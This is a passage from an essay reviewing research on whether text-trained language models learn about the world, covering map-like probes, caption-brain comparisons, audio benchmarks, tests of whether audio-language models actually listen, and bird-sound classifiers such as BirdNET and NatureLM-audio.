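They then removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle largely survived. They prove that this happens when a hidden variable controls the counts, which here would be the time of year. For example, January and February would still share neighbours such as "snow" even if no sentence mentioned both months.

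This makes it hard to treat word counts as an alternative to the view that models learn about the world. The counts follow a pattern because the seasons come in a fixed order, so a model that learns the pattern has learned something about the seasons. For months and places, then, the counts explain how a model could have acquired the geometry.

They do undermine a stronger claim, that a successful probe shows the network has worked out a map for itself. For this reason, Li and colleagues say that Gurnee and Tegmark's result needs more work before it counts as a learned world model. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the map. To show that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's answers change accordingly. Gurnee and Tegmark ran some basic experiments of this kind on single neurons that tracked location, and Barenholtz's comparison doesn't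 apply to those.

### Descriptions of scenes

A single name gives a model little context. In 2020, Gabriel Ilharco and three colleagues tested nouns in captions, using a probe to match a model's vector for each noun to the right part of a photograph. With vectors from text-trained models, the probe was good at finding the right kind of object. The vectors also helped it find the particular object in the caption, and the rest of the caption contributed a good deal to this. So the vector for "dog" in a sentence about a wet dog on a beach contains some information about that particular dog. Models also trained on images did only slightly better, and people did far better than both kinds of model.

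In 2025, Adrien Doerig and colleagues compared language models with the human brain. Eight people had each looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes while a scanner recorded their brain activity. A language model turned captions that other people had written for the photographs into vectors. Photographs whose captions had similar vectors also produced similar brain activity, especially in the areas that deal with the later stages of vision. The match was close enough for the researchers to reconstruct a fitting caption from a person's brain activity.

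Word counts explain this result less well than they explain the maps. Vectors for whole captions matched brain activity better than vectors for the separate words, so the way the model combined the words mattered. Doerig and colleagues also trained image networks to produce the caption vectors from the photographs. These networks matched brain activity better than many leading vision models trained on far more data.

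But the people who wrote the captions had looked at the photographs and chosen what to mention. The language model then arranged scenes by what was in them and what was happening, much as the later stages of human vision seem to. This doesn't show that the model represents how the light or shadows in a photograph looked. The prompt to imagine seeing, which moved Qwen3's vectors closer to those of an image encoder, also worked mainly by adding this kind of description.

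### From sight to sound

Karkada and colleagues' explanation implies that word counts will reflect how birdsongs sound only if the sound affects which words people write together. Location strongly influences nearly everything people write about places, whereas what they write about birds is probably influenced most by family, habitat and region. A text-trained model could therefore have an accurate map of which birds are related and which live in the same places, but a poor map of which sound alike.

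Barenholtz's test within countries suggests a way to tell these maps apart. Researchers could train a probe to predict the pitch of a bird's song from its name, then check whether it correctly ranks the birds within a single family. A probe that had learned only that families of small birds sing at a high pitch would fail, just as a probe that detects only countries can't order the towns within France.

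Pitch is a good candidate for such a test because, like latitude, it has agreed units. Whole songs are harder to test because they vary in pitch, rhythm and tone at once, and there is no equivalent of CIELAB that most researchers accept for them. The colour studies also suggest vocabulary will be a problem. The match with perceived colour was strongest for a few very common words that everyone uses in similar ways, and much weaker for looser descriptions. Writers on birdsong have few words as settled as "red", and depend heavily on loose ones such as "wheezy" and "thin".

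The results for places apply least to birdsong, because a town's location consists entirely of its distances and directions from other things. A model with all of those relations would be missing nothing about the location, whereas an order of colours or birdsongs leaves out how they look or sound to someone.

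## Connecting a text-trained model to recorded sound

In the robot reply, critics of Searle proposed giving a computer senses such as hearing, and engineers now routinely connect text-trained models to audio encoders. This allows a practical test, though it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. If a model has learned something usable about sounds from text, it should need only a small connector to start answering questions about recordings. Models that have learned more about sounds from text should also answer better once connected.

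### What twelve language models know about sound

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*. They used 12 open text-only models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and the Allen Institute's OLMo families, and added five proprietary models for comparison. They began with AKB-2000, a written test of 2,000 questions on 48 topics, including words that imitate sounds, music theory and types of noise. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

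The open models scored between 45.9 per cent (Llama-2-7B) and 86.4 per cent (Phi-4-14B), and the proprietary ones between 91.9 and 96.1. The proprietary scores are weak evidence about learning from text, because some of these models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, also take audio. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the questions. Two people with a background in audio checked every question but could only accept or reject it. The two proprietary models that did not help write the questions still scored about 92 and 93 per cent, so helping probably added only a few points to the others' scores.

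These results look much better than those on the pitch and loudness comparisons in AuditoryBench++, probably because most AKB-2000 questions are about facts that people write down.

The open models did worst on phonetics, the weakest of the test's six subject areas for ten of the 12 models. On average, they answered 48.7 per cent of the questions about rhyme correctly and 49.1 per cent of those about syllables and stress. Most of them failed on questions such as whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme. The scores rose from 39 per cent for Llama-2-7B to 79 per cent for Phi-4-14B, roughly in line with the models' other scores. They therefore don't look like a fixed limit, although Lu and colleagues call the weakness a fundamental limitation of training on text.

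### From captions to recordings

Next, the language models answered questions about recordings from two existing tests, MMAU and MMAR. Gemini 2.5 Pro received each recording and described it in detail. The language models then received the description and the question, but no sound.

Finally, Lu and colleagues connected eight of the open models to real audio. They used the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and a connector that converts its output into vectors like those the language model receives for tokens. They kept the encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the connector, in two steps:

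1. The language model read a written description of a recording and a request such as "Describe the audio", and wrote an answer.
2. The recording replaced the description, and training adjusted the connector to make the same answer as probable as possible.

If a is the recording, x the request and y the answer, the second step lowers

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, C(E(a)), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where E is the encoder and C is the connector. The connector thus learns to make a recording affect the language model as a description of it would. The training recordings came to 877 hours, or about five weeks of continuous sound, and nearly half of them were speech.

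| Language model | AKB-2000 | MMAU, captions | MMAU, audio | MMAR, captions | MMAR, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 85.1 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 52.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.4 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0 | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 64.5 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 49.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-4B | 70.0 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 44.2 |
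| OLMo-3-7B | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 53.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 51.6 | 47.7 |

All eight scored well above guessing with audio, although training had not changed the language models themselves. Much of this success is due to Whisper, which was trained on a huge number of recordings paired with transcripts. But all eight used the same encoder and training recordings, so these can't explain why the best model scored over 10 points higher than the worst on MMAU and almost 9 points higher on MMAR. The correlations between the text-only scores and the audio scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, which fits the prediction that models with more knowledge about sounds do better with recordings.

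Those correlations are less informative than they seem. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.95. General ability could also explain the correlations. Models that did well in one area of AKB-2000 tended to do well in all of them, and Lu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of sound reflects a model's general ability. A useful control would be to check whether scores on a chemistry or history test predict the audio scores just as well.

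### A lead that exists without any sound

Some of the gap between language models may come from guessing. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave two of the same language models the MMAU questions with neither recordings nor captions. Qwen2.5-7B, which came first on MMAU once connected to audio, answered 45.5 per cent correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B, which came last, answered 28.4 per cent. Qwen2.5 led by 17 points without sound and by 10 points with it, so Llama gained more from the recordings.

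The results on MMAR fit the same explanation. Qwen2.5 led by only 9 points without sound, and the two models scored almost the same with audio. The choice of language model may therefore matter partly because some models are better at picking a likely answer from the wording of the question.

The caption results are stronger evidence that words can convey what a listener needs, at least for the questions in MMAU and MMAR. On MMAU, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.6 per cent with the recordings and 70.9 with its own descriptions of them. On MMAR, Qwen3-8B scored 62.0 per cent with captions and 53.0 when it received the sound through the connector. Audio Flamingo 3, a dedicated audio-language model, scored 58.6.

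But these tests mostly ask about things that people would put into words. A question about which of two yellowhammers sang a particular opening would be much harder to answer from a caption. For speech, models' scores with captions correlated strongly with their scores with audio, at 0.81. The correlations were weaker for music and other sounds, which would include birdsong. Lu and colleagues think the training included too few such recordings, so the audio side limited every model's performance.

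### Whether audio-language models listen

If a language model can guess many answers without sound, an audio-language model might also be guessing, even when it has the recording. Foo and colleagues removed the audio from three tests and compared the scores of eight audio-language models. One MMAU question, about the source of "the moo sound", can be answered without listening.

| Test | Score with audio | Score without audio | Chance | Share of the above-chance score kept |
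|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 42% |

Foo and colleagues emphasise that the models kept 60 to 72 per cent of their scores. This figure exaggerates the problem, because a model that guessed at random would also keep a good part of its score. The last column corrects for guessing and suggests that the recordings were responsible for more than half of the models' performance. The exception is the part of MMAU-Pro about sounds other than speech and music, where the average fell by only 2.9 points, from 44.5 to 41.6.

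Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five pieces and gave the models one piece at a time. Of the questions that the models answered correctly only with audio, they got just 3.0 to 4.2 per cent wrong on every piece. Foo and colleagues conclude that these tests rarely require the whole recording. However, a model guessing at random on five pieces would get at least one right 76 per cent of the time, so some of the correct answers were probably luck.

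Replacing a recording with the wrong one shows more about a model's use of audio than removing it does. In *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors* (2026), Qwen3-Omni answered 88 per cent of 19,480 training questions correctly with the right recording, 59 per cent with empty audio and 47 per cent with a recording chosen at random. It needed the right recording for only about a quarter of the questions, but the wrong recordings misled it, which could happen only if it was using the audio. In *Mizar* (2026), two very small audio-language models lost between 6 and 9 points on MMAU when silence or an unrelated recording replaced the right one.

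A model may score much lower without audio because it refuses to answer, so a large drop doesn't prove that a test requires listening. On the Spanish speech questions in *ESCUCHA* (2026), a text-only Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 41 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for random answers. Two text-only Gemma models scored close to chance, but they had refused to answer a third to a half of the questions. *GlobeAudio* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni-Flash's score fell sharply without sound and attributes this to questions that can't be answered from general knowledge.

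The clearest evidence that these systems can use audio comes from a competition whose organisers first removed questions that models could answer without it. *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how they played silence to several audio-language models and dropped every question that more than one still answered correctly. They also dropped questions where a model gave the correct option the highest probability without sound, and questions that a text-only model could answer from common sense. People then checked the remaining 3,000. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. The median score of the 36 entries was 50.9 per cent and the best was 58.3, so the systems were getting a good deal of information from the recordings. All 36 got the same 233 questions wrong.

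### When words and sounds disagree

An audio-language model that receives both words and sounds often relies more on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with emotions in speech. In one condition, actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in angry, sad or cheerful voices, so only the voice revealed the emotion. Five audio models scored between 16.5 and 34.9 per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Guessing would score 12.5 per cent, and always choosing the most common emotion would score 16.9.

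Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly transcribe speech instead of listening to it. That is a little too strong, since the best score is more than twice what always giving the most common answer would get. But Qwen2.5-Omni's score dropped from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent when it received the transcript along with the recording. The models did even worse with laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, scoring between 15.7 and 22.7 per cent, while always naming the most common emotion would have scored 32.6.

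A false written description can override a recording almost completely. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), Qwen2-Audio answered 87.5 per cent of questions about recordings correctly, but only 1.5 per cent when a written description contradicted the sound. The prompt presented the description as derived from the recording, so a model might reasonably have given it some weight. But a person told that a recording was of a dog would still object if she heard a cuckoo. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) found a similar preference for text in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, another audio-language model, across eight languages.

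An audio-language model's answer about birdsong may therefore depend on how the question is worded. If someone plays it a recording of a pine bunting and asks what the yellowhammer is singing, it may describe the bread-and-cheese rhythm from its training text. A correct description of a real yellowhammer would then be weak evidence that the model had used the recording.

### Naming birds from recordings

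A bird-call classifier can't make this mistake, because its only input is sound. BirdNET, a widely used one, learned from recordings that people had labelled with species names. It gives a new recording a score for each species on a fixed list.

Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2024) connected animal recordings to language in *NatureLM-audio* by joining Llama-3.1-8B to BEATs, the audio encoder that Wang and colleagues compared with Qwen3. Besides training the connector, they adjusted the encoder and added small trainable parts to the language model. The training data included over 10,000 hours from Xeno-canto, a public archive of bird sounds, along with recordings of other animals, speech and music. In some training prompts, the system had to choose among as many as 36 species, often close relatives of the right one. It can also describe a recording, distinguish a song from a call and use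 written notes about place and season.

The most direct comparison uses 3,620 recordings of 264 bird species, where guessing would score about 0.4 per cent. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader evaluation, provides the figures for Qwen3-Omni and version 1.1 of NatureLM-audio.

| System | What it learned from | Species identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
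| Llama-3.1-8B, without audio | Text | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Text, images and general audio | 4.0% |
| BirdNET | Labelled bird recordings | 60.9% |
| Perch, another classifier | Labelled bird recordings | 74.4% |
| NatureLM-audio 1.0 | Text and labelled animal recordings | 77.8% |
| NatureLM-audio 1.1 | The same, with more recordings | 80.8% |

Robinson and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because BirdNET and Perch had trained on data that overlapped with the test recordings. That should have helped the two classifiers, yet NatureLM-audio still beat them. BirdNET did better on recordings of the dawn chorus, in which several birds sing at once, scoring 0.49 to NatureLM-audio's 0.31 on a scale that penalises both missed birds and false reports.

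BirdNET therefore understands birdsong in the sense of recognising it. It may also have some of the matching structure. Plachouras and colleagues cite evidence that the vectors of networks trained on birds also help classify other animals' sounds, so the vectors must capture similarities that go beyond the list of species. But BirdNET can't give a fitting reply or state a fact about a song, and the yellowhammer's name is only a label to it, as 夜莺 was to the man in the room.

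### Birds the system had never received

Robinson and colleagues left 200 species, mostly birds, out of NatureLM-audio's training. The model still identified 34.3 per cent of recordings of these species, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. Its training data had included many recordings of closely related species from the same genera. A model that had no pine bunting recordings in its training could have recognised the song as a bunting's, then used written knowledge of which other buntings exist to help identify the species.

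The scoring allows a simpler explanation. When the system's answer wasn't on the list of 200 names, Robinson and colleagues replaced it with the listed name that differed from it by the fewest letter changes. Suppose a recording was of a pine bunting, *Emberiza leucocephalos*, and the system answered with the yellowhammer, *Emberiza citrinella*, which wasn't on the list. The scoring could have changed this wrong answer to the right one because both names begin with *Emberiza*.

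The results with different kinds of name are consistent with this. The system identified only 18.1 per cent of the recordings when it used common names. It did best when it wrote out the whole classification from phylum to species, which gives related animals many more letters in common. With species from new families, the full classification raised the score from 3.5 to 30.8 per cent. Robinson and colleagues suggest that these longer names help the system to use relationships between species, which may also be true. In either case, recognising a song as some kind of bunting is an achievement, but a smaller one than identifying a species that was new to the system.

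### What the bird models can and can't report

General audio-language models can detect a bird in a recording without being able to identify the species. When Plachouras and colleagues asked whether a recording contained a bird, Qwen3-Omni was right 90 per cent of the time. Its score fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when they replaced the recordings with noise. The paper's main results give it only 68.4 per cent on bird detection, but both figures are above chance, which shows that it used the audio. On a separate set of field recordings, it identified the species barely 1 per cent of the time and mostly answered "Bird" or "None". A model like this can therefore give fitting replies about a yellowhammer without being able to recognise one in a recording.

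NatureLM-audio has nearly the opposite problem. Version 1.0 averaged 53.6 per cent at naming species on those field recordings, but was right only 56 to 63 per cent of the time about whether a bird was present. A listener who could name the species would know that it was a bird. The system had learned to answer particular kinds of question, and couldn't apply its ability to recognise songs to every question that called for it. After further training on questions about whether a bird was present, a later version reached 91.5 per cent on them.

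It also answered factual questions about the sound poorly. Version 1.0's estimates of a call's average pitch were off by about 4,100 vibrations per second on familiar species, roughly the pitch of the yellowhammer's last note. Training the later version on acoustic measurements reduced this error to 253. On species it hadn't trained on, the error fell from 360 to 125. Plachouras and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had learned to estimate pitch from the audio instead of recalling what is typical of a species.

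The paper's control experiment makes this doubtful. Qwen2.5, told to guess without a recording, was off by only 79 on the unfamiliar species, a smaller error than the trained system made with the audio. It was off by more than 4,200 on the familiar ones. The unfamiliar animals in this test probably had similar, low voices, so guessing one well-chosen number for all of them could give a small error.

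NatureLM-audio therefore understands bird sounds in two senses. It recognises them well, and it gives fitting replies to the kinds of question it trained on. With extra training it also gets some facts about pitch right. These experiments didn't compare how the model arranges songs internally with how listeners judge them, so they don't show whether the two structures match.

Some questions in the control experiments asked which of several species in a recording had the highest voice. Without the recording, the text-only Qwen3-30B chose correctly 46.7 per cent of the time. It was right 31.9 per cent of the time when asked which species called first, something nobody could work out from the names. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the model had learned something from text about which animals have higher voices.
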